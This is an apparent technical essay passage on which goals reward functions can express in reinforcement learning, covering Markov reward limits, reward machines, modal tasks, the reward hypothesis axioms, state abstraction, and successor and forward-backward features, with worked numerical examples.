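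For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, this makes death the worst possible outcome and means that an extra copy of itself is never bad. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to them. People can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, and the theory cannot represent that preference. Kosoy and Appel noticed the problem but were unsure what to make of it. They suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be flawed, that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, or that one should accept the strange conclusion.

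They had also noticed an easy way out, which was to keep only the hypotheses in which as little computation is running as the agent's beliefs permit. They rejected it because they expected it to interfere with learning. The *conservative bridge transform*, which Ogren published in 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, develops this idea. It starts with those minimal hypotheses and adds back only what the theory's consistency conditions require. The agent can now believe that a computation is not running, so the worst case for an empty world no longer includes the red room. In the example, the agent acts on the losses in the middle column and prefers an empty world to the red room.

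The conservative transform has roughly the drawback that Kosoy and Appel expected. When an agent narrows its beliefs about physics and mathematics, it can gain new possibilities about what is running, which never happens with the original transform. For example, if there is a single computation with two conceivable results and the physical world has only one possible state, an agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the computation is not running, since nothing physical depends on it. If the agent then becomes certain of the result, it concludes that the computation *is* running, because in this theory one cannot know a result that nothing has computed. Nobody yet knows how much this matters for learning, because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no learning theory and no regret bounds with either transform.

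## Tasks that no reward on states can express

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of goal than any of these, a reward function. According to the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards in finite environments. They asked whether a designer, Alice, can always convey the task she has in mind by giving a learner, Bob, a reward function to maximize. This requires defining "task" without mentioning reward, which they did in three ways. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. It can be an ordering of policies, so that Alice can call some great,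 some good and some terrible. Or it can be an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This last kind can convey a task like "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point within twenty".

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest possible value from the starting state. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. For each of their three definitions of a task, they found tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

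### Different music in two rooms

Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall and plays either jazz or folk in each room. Its state is the room it is in, and its action is the music it plays. The designer wants different music in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Abel and colleagues call this kind of task "XOR-like", after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the robot must choose each action in exactly one state.

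Let V₁₂ be the value of playing jazz in the kitchen and folk in the hall, and name the other three policies in the same way. The robot starts in the kitchen, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its discounted visits to the kitchen then add up to 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, and its visits to the hall to 0.9 + 0.9³ + … ≈ 4.74. The music doesn't affect where the robot goes, so these totals are the same for every policy. If kᵢ is the reward for music i in the kitchen and hⱼ is the reward for music j in the hall, then

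Vᵢⱼ = 5.26 kᵢ + 4.74 hⱼ.

Each policy's value is a sum of one term per room, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = 5.26 (k₁ + k₂) + 4.74 (h₁ + h₂) = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

Suppose both wanted policies are optimal, with value V*. The left side is 2V*, so V₁₁ + V₂₂ is also 2V*. Neither term can exceed V*, the highest possible value, so both must equal V*. Playing jazz everywhere and playing folk everywhere are then optimal too. The looser version of the task also fails, because if both wanted policies were better than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

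Abel and colleagues' environment for this case has the same structure. In their proof, the trajectories go from the first state to the second under either action. Miura's (2023) calculations for the same environment, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, are consistent with the state alternating at every step.

The sum argument works only where actions don't change which states the agent visits, but Abel and colleagues state that the task is inexpressible under any transition function. To see why, suppose both wanted policies are optimal. If the agent visits both states under each policy, then both actions are optimal in each state, so every combination of them is optimal, including the unwanted ones. If one of the wanted policies never reaches the second state, changing its action there turns it into an unwanted policy with the same value.

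A designer might pick one arrangement and give a reward of 1 for jazz in the kitchen and for folk in the hall. The robot would then learn something acceptable, but the values would be V₁₂ = 10, V₁₁ = 5.26, V₂₂ = 4.74 and V₂₁ = 0, so the reverse arrangement, which the designer likes just as much, would come last. How much this matters depends on how one defines a task. If a task is a single deterministic policy, some Markov reward always expresses it, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prefer to define a task as an ordering of policies, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

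### Adding memory to the state

The robot's current state is enough to predict which room comes next. But the state "hall" is the same for every history that ends in the hall, and the designer's goal depends on what the robot played before it got there. If the state also records the last music played, a reward of 1 for changing the music expresses the task.

Another example from Abel and colleagues is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the position (x, y) and the robot may start on any square. If a reward makes "always go right", "always go up", "always go left" and "always go down" all optimal, then every move is optimal on every square. Every policy is therefore optimal, including one that zigzags. If the state also records the first direction taken, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each later move in that direction and 0 for any other move, so that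 only runs that never turn get the full reward.

This proof works only if the paths cross. If the robot always starts on the same square and never slips, the four straight paths don't cross, and a reward on positions can single them out. A blog post by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), with the same title as the paper, gives an example that holds even under these conditions. The robot has to go all the way around an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes use the same squares, so if both are optimal, it is also optimal to step back and forth between two squares forever.

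Memory makes the state space larger. On the seven-by-seven grid, recording the first direction turns 49 states into 245: 49 for a robot that hasn't moved yet, plus 49 for each of the four directions. A learner that treats every state separately has to learn about each square up to five times. Recording the last ten moves would take about 51 million states. If the state is the whole history, no state ever recurs, so such a learner could never reuse what it learned in one. For a similar reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

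A *reward machine* is a small automaton that stores only the information about the past that the task needs. It changes its internal state when certain events happen and outputs a reward that depends on that state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes one for a mining task, which outputs 1 if the agent reaches the marketplace after collecting gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum. Standard learning algorithms work on the combined state of environment and machine. But a machine with finitely many states can't count without limit, so it can't express "unload as many crates as you loaded" when the number of crates is unbounded. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) builds reward machines whose richer memory lets them count.

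In all these cases, the designer has to know which fact about the past to record.

### Testing whether a task is expressible

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. A designer who knows the environment can calculate these weights before choosing any rewards. The task then becomes a set of linear conditions on the rewards. All acceptable policies must have the same value, and each unacceptable policy must have a value lower by at least a margin ε. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the rewards within a fixed range that make ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is zero, no suitable reward function exists.

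For the music task, the conditions include V₁₁ ≤ V₁₂ − ε and V₂₂ ≤ V₁₂ − ε. Adding them gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ ≤ 2V₁₂ − 2ε. But V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ = 2V₁₂, so ε can't be positive.

With three actions, there are 81 policies for 4 states and about 3.5 billion for 20, so the algorithm avoids listing them all by comparing the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. Starting from an unacceptable policy, these changes must produce a fringe policy before they produce an acceptable one. So if every fringe policy is worse than the acceptable policies, every other unacceptable policy is too.

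The same reasoning shows that every environment with at least two states and two actions has an inexpressible task. If a task is expressible, a path of improvements that starts at an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in one state. If exactly two policies are acceptable and they differ in two states, no such chain exists, so the task is inexpressible. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, state the result for every finite environment, which is slightly too strong, because every set of acceptable actions is expressible in an environment with only one state.

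The four policies in the music example give 15 possible tasks, each a set of acceptable policies. Nine of these tasks are expressible in the strict sense and 13 in the looser sense. All four tasks with a single acceptable policy are expressible. Six tasks have two acceptable policies, and the four expressible ones are those whose policies play the same music in one of the rooms.

Abel and colleagues ran a larger version of this count by computer. For each data point, they sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and, most strikingly, as those policies differed more from each other. The looser definition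 made clearly more tasks expressible. They warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't limited to contrived examples, but it doesn't measure how often designers meet one in practice, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random.

When the algorithm finds a reward, a learner can use it. Abel and colleagues specified two very cautious policies as acceptable in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them using the computed reward, but learned slightly different policies using the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

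Finding that a task is inexpressible can be useful. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the algorithms to identify when a state description may be insufficient for the task.

### One task in several environments

All of this assumes that the designer knows the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both.

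In their example, the agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability and has two buttons, A and B. In the first environment, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other room. In the second, the effects are swapped. The task is to press A in room 1 and B in room 2. In the first environment, this takes the agent to room 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 expresses the task. In the second, the same button presses take the agent to room 2 and keep it there, so the rewards must be reversed.

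This example works only when the reward depends only on the room. A reward of 1 for pressing the right button in each room would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that also depend on the action, but they don't prove it.

### What the agent could do

Skalse and Abate identify a class of tasks that a reward on actions can't express either. They call these tasks *modal* because the tasks concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent can follow this instruction without ever returning, as long as it never enters a state from which it can't return.

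Two buildings have the same rooms, but the storeroom door locks behind the robot in only one of them. The robot can either wait in the lobby, where it starts, or go into the storeroom and wait there. Going into the storeroom violates the instruction if the door locks, but both policies are fine if it doesn't. The robot that waits in the storeroom never tries the door, so each policy produces the same states and actions in both buildings. Any reward on states and actions therefore gives each policy the same value in both. But a correct reward would have to rank the lobby higher in the building where the door locks and rank the two policies equally in the other, so no reward on states and actions is correct in both buildings.

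Memory doesn't help because the robot's whole history is the same in both buildings. The buildings differ in what would have happened if the robot had tried to leave.

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function R(s, a, τ), where τ is the environment's transition function. An example is a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the start is unreachable. They prove that for each environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal one, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on τ.

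A designer who knows about the lock could therefore put a penalty on the storeroom. Skalse and Abate argue that this isn't enough, because the designer would have to list every state the agent can't return from, and reinforcement learning is meant to specify tasks for environments that nobody has fully described.

The robot could instead make the list itself. If it has a model of the building, it can search for a path back from each room, and its reward can depend on the result. This amounts to adding "the storeroom door locks" to the state, which puts the two buildings in different cells. Kosoy's instrumental states already separate them, because trying the door would reveal the difference. The robot still has to learn about the lock, and if nobody tells it, it may have to get locked in first.

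Modal tasks are worth this trouble because they can be more robust than ordinary ones. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent trained in a simulation and then used in the real world. If the simulation underestimates some dangers, the agent has more margin for error if it avoids every state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state than if it avoids only the unsafe states themselves. They also think modal terms are a natural way to describe avoiding side effects. A robot that has to remain able to restore a room to its original condition would avoid breaking a vase even if its designer never mentioned vases, provided that its state space includes them.

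### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for two kinds of task that are more familiar. One is balancing several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking.

Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety, and the designer ranks policies by their lower score. The balanced policy is best, because its lower score is 4 and the others' is 0. With weights w for speed and 1 − w for safety, the policies are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two values is always at least 5, so no weighting ranks the balanced policy first. Strict priorities, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", are also impossible to express except in degenerate cases.

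The other kind of task involves risk aversion. A cautious designer may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a function with diminishing returns, such as the square root, to the total. But a Markov reward can't reproduce this by applying the function at each step. If an agent receives rewards of 9 and then 16, the square root of the total is 5, while the square roots of the two rewards add up to 7. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their totals differ only by a positive scaling factor and a constant. These differences don't affect the agent's attitude to risk.

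The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including sequences that are impossible in a given environment. If the paths in an environment branch and never rejoin, only one path leads to each state, and a suitable reward can exist. This is the same remedy as before, since the state then records the agent's past.

A designer can also keep the state space and replace the single quantity to maximize with a list of constraints. In Miura's version, there are several rewards, and the agent must reach a minimum discounted total on each. Two rewards are enough for the music task. One gives +1 each time the robot plays folk, with a minimum of 2, and the other gives −1 each time, with a minimum of −8. Together they require the discounted amount of folk to lie between 2 and 8. The two wanted policies have 4.74 and 5.26, while the unwanted ones have 0 and 10. Miura proves that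 this method can pick out any set of deterministic policies, using at most one reward per unacceptable policy, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one.

Abel and Ho also point to more recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) on agents that track a running total, or "stock", which allows goals such as keeping that total within a range. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language, and the preferences over behaviour that rewards represent to its meaning. On this view, Markov reward is one goal language among many. It can express only a limited range of goals, but it has the great practical advantage of suiting the efficient algorithms already used for planning and learning.

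### When the reward hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply to these counterexamples by working out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the designer always prefers the histories the first policy produces.

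Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't go round in circles.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when everything else is equal.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

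These four conditions are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. They guarantee that each history has a utility u, so the designer can set each step's reward to the change in u that the step produces. The rewards then add up to the utility of the complete history. But computing such a reward may require remembering the whole history.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends on t but not on A or B:

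u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward expresses it, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. They also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The music task violates the fifth axiom. Let A be folk in the hall and B be jazz in the hall. A is better if the robot has just played jazz in the kitchen, so u(A) must be greater than u(B), but B is better if it has just played folk there, so u(A) must be less than u(B).

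The fifth axiom is better understood as a condition on what counts as a step, since it would be odd to call this preference irrational. If each step also records the last music played, the contradiction disappears. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer's observations contain more than the agent's, including the state of a reward machine. They treat some risk-sensitive goals in the same way. Suppose an agent receives a payment of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1, and the designer strongly dislikes variance in the total. The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first payment, so that the total is always 1, which requires the state to record the first payment.

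If a goal violates independence, no amount of memory makes it expressible as a reward on states. Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants the fastest deliveries possible, subject to an average of at most 0.2 broken vases per day. The careful route breaks 0.1 per day and the fast route 0.6, so the designer prefers the careful route. Now suppose the robot has a three-in-four chance of staying at home each day. The averages fall to 0.025 and 0.15, so both routes meet the limit and the designer prefers the fast one. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can also violate continuity, and conclude that such goals don't always fit their notion of a goal.

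How much the theorem settles depends on whether one accepts its axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept the theorem but point out that expressing a goal as a Markov reward requires the goal to satisfy all five axioms. They question completeness in particular, because some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable.

The theorem does not cover modal tasks. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, and two policies that produce the same histories must count as equally good. The robot in the locked storeroom and the robot in the unlocked one have the same history, so under this definition no goal can rank one above the other unless the designer's observations include the lock.

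## State abstraction: which rewards survive when states are merged

Most of the remedies for inexpressible tasks add information to the state, such as the last music played or whether a door locks. Designers often have good reason to merge states instead, because a learner with fewer states needs less experience. But as the example of wet paint in the hallway showed, an abstraction that loses nothing for one goal can make another inexpressible.

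### What each kind of abstraction preserves

Abel surveys a classification by Lihong Li and colleagues, which sorts abstractions by the condition that any two merged states must meet. Several of the conditions use the optimal action value Q*(s, a). This is the expected discounted total of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Four of the types are:

| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may share a cell only if |
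|---|---|
| The model (bisimulation) | every action gives the same reward and the same probability of reaching each cell |
| The optimal action values | every action has the same Q* |
| The best action and its value | the same action is best and has the same Q* |
| Only the best action | the same action is best |

Each condition is weaker than the one above it, so the lower types allow more merging.

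Suppose a robot can go east or west from each of two rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9. Going east from the first room gives a reward of 9 immediately. Going east from the second gives nothing at first and 10 one step later, which is also worth 9. If going west is worth nothing in either room, the rooms have the same optimal action values, so an abstraction that preserves only those values may merge them. A bisimulation may not, because the immediate rewards differ. If going west is instead worth 5 in the second room, east is still the best action in both rooms and still worth 9, so the rooms may be merged only by an abstraction that preserves just the best action and its value, or just the best action. If the delayed reward is 100 instead of 10, going east is worth 90 in the second room, so only an abstraction that preserves just the best action may merge them.

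All four conditions mention rewards or values, so none applies to an abstraction until someone has specified a reward. For example, suppose the delivery robot that cannot register vases receives a reward of 10 per parcel, and broken vases never get in its way. Its abstraction is then a bisimulation, because the vase has no effect on the reward or on which cell comes next. Abel describes several algorithms that use statistical tests to find and remove irrelevant variables. Such an algorithm could remove the vase from the robot's state without reducing the number of parcels delivered, but it would then be impossible to express a later penalty for broken vases in terms of that state.

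For at least the first three types, no abstraction that merges states is lossless for every reward. For any two states, we can define a reward that is 1 in the first and 0 everywhere else. The first state is then worth more than the second, because an agent in the second has to wait at least one step for its first reward. These types therefore can't merge the two states for that reward.

The fourth type can fail even for the reward it was built for. Suppose the designer's +10 or −10 arrives one step after the delivery, as the robot drives back to the depot. Driving back is the best action whether the vase is whole or broken, so this type may merge the two "delivered" states. The robot can still represent the best policy, because it chooses its route at the depot, which is a separate state. But if it plans with the merged model, it values both routes equally, just as the vase-blind robot did.

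This may explain an apparent conflict in Abel's thesis, which lists this type of abstraction as having zero value loss but also states that it does not always preserve the optimal policy. Abel defines value loss by the best policy the agent could represent, which may differ from the one it would find by planning in the merged model. So an agent can be able to represent the optimal policy but not the goal that would lead it to choose that policy.

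### Merging states that are only similar

Two states rarely have exactly equal values, and an agent usually has to solve a task before it knows the optimal action values. Abel therefore studies abstractions that merge states when their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent then follows the best policy of the merged model, its loss in any state is at most

2ε · R_max / (1 − γ)².

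R_max is the largest possible reward, which Abel sets to 1, with 0 as the smallest. The other terms come from the three steps of the proof. Merging states whose values differ by up to ε makes the action values in the merged model wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action and underrate another by that amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the loss is multiplied by the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

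With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. If ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2. If ε = 0.05, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, the bound already guarantees nothing at ε = 0.005. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very similar states, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. In Abel's experiments, a larger ε always gave fewer cells and a larger loss, but the loss for a given reduction in cells varied from task to task.

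One practical difficulty is that similarity isn't transitive. One state may be within ε of a second, and the second within ε of a third, while the first and third are nearly 2ε apart. Abel avoids this by dividing the range of values into intervals of width d and merging states whose values fall in the same interval for every action. The same bound then holds with d in place of ε.

The size of ε also depends on the reward. In Abel's hallway, merging all the positions in a row gives ε = 0 for the goal of reaching the exit. If touching the wet paint on the left wall reduces the reward by 0.1, the same merging gives an ε of at least 0.1, because the return from moving forward along the wall is at least 0.1 lower than from moving forward in the middle. With γ = 0.9, the bound then guarantees nothing.

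### Goals as weighted sums of features

A designer who wants one agent to serve many goals could choose a family of rewards in advance and preserve only those. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses weighted sums of features. A *feature* assigns a number to each state (or, in the paper's full version, to each step). If f(s) is the list of feature values in state s, the family contains every reward of the form r(s) = w · f(s), where w is a list of weights. For example, as an animal gets thirsty or hungry, the weights on water and food change while the features stay the same.

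The *successor features* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent expects when it follows that policy. To find the policy's value for a new reward, the agent multiplies these totals by the new weights and adds the results. Suppose one feature marks the rooms upstairs and another marks the rooms downstairs. With a discount factor of 0.9, one policy might have successor features (6, 4) and another (2, 8). If the reward is 1 per step upstairs and 0 per step downstairs, the policies' values are 6 and 2. If the weights change to −1 and 0.5, the policies' values become −4 and 2, so the agent can switch to the second policy without learning anything new about the building.

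Barreto and colleagues also show how to combine a library of policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library. Apart from estimation errors, the combined policy is at least as good as the best one in the library. Later methods, known as universal successor features, learn a policy for every set of weights on the features. If the learning is exact, the agent has an optimal policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

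Barreto and colleagues point out that this form of reward is not restrictive in itself, because a designer can always make the desired reward one of the features. But this helps only with rewards the designer knows about before training, since a new reward may not be a weighted sum of the existing features.

### What happens to other rewards

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, study agents that should be able to take on any reward at all. A *zero-shot* agent first learns about its environment without any rewards. When someone gives it a reward function, it has to produce a good policy immediately, without further learning or planning. If it uses successor features, it replaces the reward with the closest weighted sum of its features. Closest means the smallest average squared error over the states in its training data. The weights are

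w = E[f fᵀ]⁻¹ E[f r],

where f is the feature vector, r is the reward and E is the average over the data. The term E[f r] measures how strongly each feature goes together with the reward. The inverse matrix corrects for features that overlap or differ in scale.

Suppose there are four equally frequent states, A, B, C and D. One feature marks A and B, and the other marks C and D. The designer wants the agent to go to A and stay out of B.

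| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Designer's reward | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward the agent uses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature equals 1 with probability ½, and they are never both 1, so E[f fᵀ] has ½ on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and its inverse has 2 on the diagonal. E[f r] is ((3 − 1)/4, 0) = (½, 0), so the weights are (1, 0). The agent therefore values A and B equally and heads for B whenever B is easier to reach than A. If the designer's reward is (1, −1, 0, 0), both weights are zero, so the agent has no goal.

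The agent may know whether it is in A or B and use that knowledge to find its way, but its goals are defined over a single cell containing both. An agent with successor features (6, 4) expects six discounted visits to A or B and values them at 6. If one of those visits is to A and five are to B, the policy is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to the designer.

When each feature marks one cell, as here, the fitted reward is the average reward within the cell, weighted by how often each state occurs in the training data. If the agent visited B four times as often as A, the average is (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, so the agent avoids A as well as B. The designer gave the same reward in both cases, but the agent's exploration reversed its goal.

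The agent's features cannot express this goal, so more examples of the reward would not help. The weights would still converge to (1, 0). This failure can look like a misidentified goal, because the agent confidently pursues something the designer didn't ask for. The agent would misidentify the goal if the designer wanted the expressible reward (2, 2, 0, 0) but gave examples only from C and D, which contain no evidence about the first weight.

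Even features that distinguish every state can leave most goals inexpressible. Touati and colleagues tested agents on reaching particular points in a simulated maze, and several standard methods for learning features produced no good policies. The researchers think this is because the coordinates (x, y) already describe the state well, so these methods had nothing to improve. A weighted sum of x and y can only slope in one direction. If the maze is a square, with coordinates measured from its centre and data spread evenly over it, a goal at the centre gives weights of zero. A goal a little above and to the right of the centre gives a reward that keeps rising to the top right corner. Both goals pass the constant-on-cells test for the agent's states, but the agent's features cannot express them.

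### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose the features, or an algorithm to learn them by some separate criterion. *Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn them from the way the agent moves. They approximate how often the agent will visit each state in the future. For a current state s, an action a and a future state s′, the expected discounted number of visits to s′ is roughly

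F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′).

F is a list of numbers for the agent's current situation, and B is a list of numbers for a state s′ it may reach. ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. The list z identifies the policy the agent is following. When the agent receives a reward r, it computes z = E[r B] and then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

If the approximation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward. But Touati and colleagues explain that an exact representation of a continuous space needs infinitely many numbers. With lists of length d, the policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d components of B. Forward-backward representations therefore have the same kind of limit as successor features, but the designer can increase d without inventing new features.

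The designer also decides what information B receives. In an earlier experiment with images, Touati and Ollivier let F use the whole image but gave B only the agent's position. This makes learning easier, and it covers any reward that is a function of position, including nonlinear ones. But a reward for the colour of a wall or the condition of a vase could not be expressed if the colour or condition varied while the agent's position stayed the same.

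### When the missing part does no harm

An agent can behave well even when its features fit the reward poorly. Touati and colleagues consider a ring of n positions, where the agent can move one step left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, are enough to give an optimal policy for reaching any position. Suppose the ring has 12 positions, like the hours on a clock, and the reward is 1 at three o'clock and 0 elsewhere. The fitted reward is a wave that peaks at 1/6 at three o'clock and falls to −1/6 at nine o'clock. The agent takes the shortest route to three o'clock if it always moves towards higher fitted reward.

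By the usual measure, this fit is worse than the one in the four-state example, because it misses 83% of the mean square of the reward, compared with 80% for the reward (3, −1, 0, 0). But the missing part doesn't affect which way the agent should go. For other goals on the clock, it does. If the reward is 1 at both three and nine o'clock, the two waves cancel, and the agent has no goal. If the designer wants the agent to avoid three o'clock and doesn't mind where else it goes, the agent heads for nine.

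In some environments, the missing part never matters, whatever the reward. Suppose the agent in the four-state example chooses between two doors. The first leads to A or B with equal probability, and the second leads to C or D with equal probability. For the reward (3, −1, 0, 0), the first door is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, the same as under the fitted reward. The agent can't seek A without an equal risk of B, so it loses nothing by treating them alike.

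Touati and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the transition probabilities are *low-rank*, meaning that the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a has the form

P(s′ | s, a) = χ(s, a) · μ(s′) · ρ(s′),

where χ and μ are short lists of numbers, and the agent uses μ as its features. The expected reward after an action is then χ(s, a) · E[μ r], so the reward affects it only through E[μ r]. Fitting a reward by least squares always leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the features, so E[μ × remainder] = 0. The remainder therefore adds nothing to the expected reward after any action, now or later. Every action has the same value under the fitted reward as under the original, and a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.

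The exception is exact, but its condition rarely holds. In a physical system with short time steps, the next state is close to the current one, so it depends on fine details of the current state that a few numbers can't capture. Touati and colleagues argue that low-rank approximations make more sense for the long-run visits that forward-backward representations model than for single steps.

The paper's example is an agent that moves at random on a ring of 100 positions. One reward rises and falls once around the ring, and another rises and falls ten times. After one step, the expected reward is 99.8% of its starting value for the slow pattern and 81% for the fast one, so both patterns matter for short-term predictions. Over a long future with almost no discounting, the expected rewards add up to about 507 times the starting value for the slow pattern and about 5 times for the fast one. A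 model with few components can therefore leave out fast patterns with little error in its long-run predictions, but it loses accuracy on fine-grained goals, such as visiting every tenth position.

### Which features are best?

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asks which features give the best performance on average if the designer doesn't know what the agent's tasks will be. The answer requires a probability distribution over tasks. Ollivier uses three:

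- dense random rewards, with an independent Gaussian value for each state and action;
- a single random goal, drawn from the training data;
- a random number of rewards at random places, with random sizes and signs.

The same features are best for all three. They are the rewards for which the choice of action makes the most difference, relative to the size of the reward. Ollivier measures this using the *advantage* of each action, which is its value minus the average value of the actions that a reference policy would take in the same state. The best d features are the d independent rewards with the largest mean squared advantage relative to their size.

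In a deterministic environment, these features depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is close to 1, the best features vary slowly across the environment, because a patient agent mainly needs to know which region to head for. Ollivier describes them as the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues. Here Δ = I − γP, where I leaves a function unchanged, P averages it over the next step of the reference policy, and the star denotes the same operator with time reversed. If γ is close to 0, the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions, so the best features capture fine differences between those rewards.

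This result is more informative than a comparison of how well features fit, because Ollivier also proves that for the dense random rewards and the random goals, the average squared error of the fit depends only on the number of features. With N combinations of state and action and d features, the error is N − d. In a world of four equally frequent states with one action each, any two features therefore miss half of a random reward on average. Choosing a better set of the same number of features can't reduce the total error over all rewards, but it can shift the error to rewards where it does less damage.

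The choice of distribution therefore determines which goals the agent can have. A designer who expects tasks that separate A from B could use one feature for A and one for B. The agent would then represent (3, −1, 0, 0) perfectly but treat every reward on C and D as zero. Ollivier's three distributions don't favour particular states in this way, and they are sensible defaults for someone who knows nothing about the tasks. They are still not neutral, because they don't account for how much people care about each reward, and the random goals come only from states in the training data. If no vase broke during training, the task of reaching a broken vase has probability zero, so the distribution gives no reason to keep a feature for it.

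The theorem assumes a strong penalty for departing from the reference policy, and Ollivier says it is unclear how far the result extends when the agent can depart from it more freely. The theorem also doesn't provide an algorithm for learning the best features. But it may help explain an earlier comparison of eleven methods on 13 tasks by Touati and colleagues, in which the two methods closest to Ollivier's optimum scored highest. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of the score of an agent trained on each task's reward, and successor features based on a related operator, the graph Laplacian, reached 74%.

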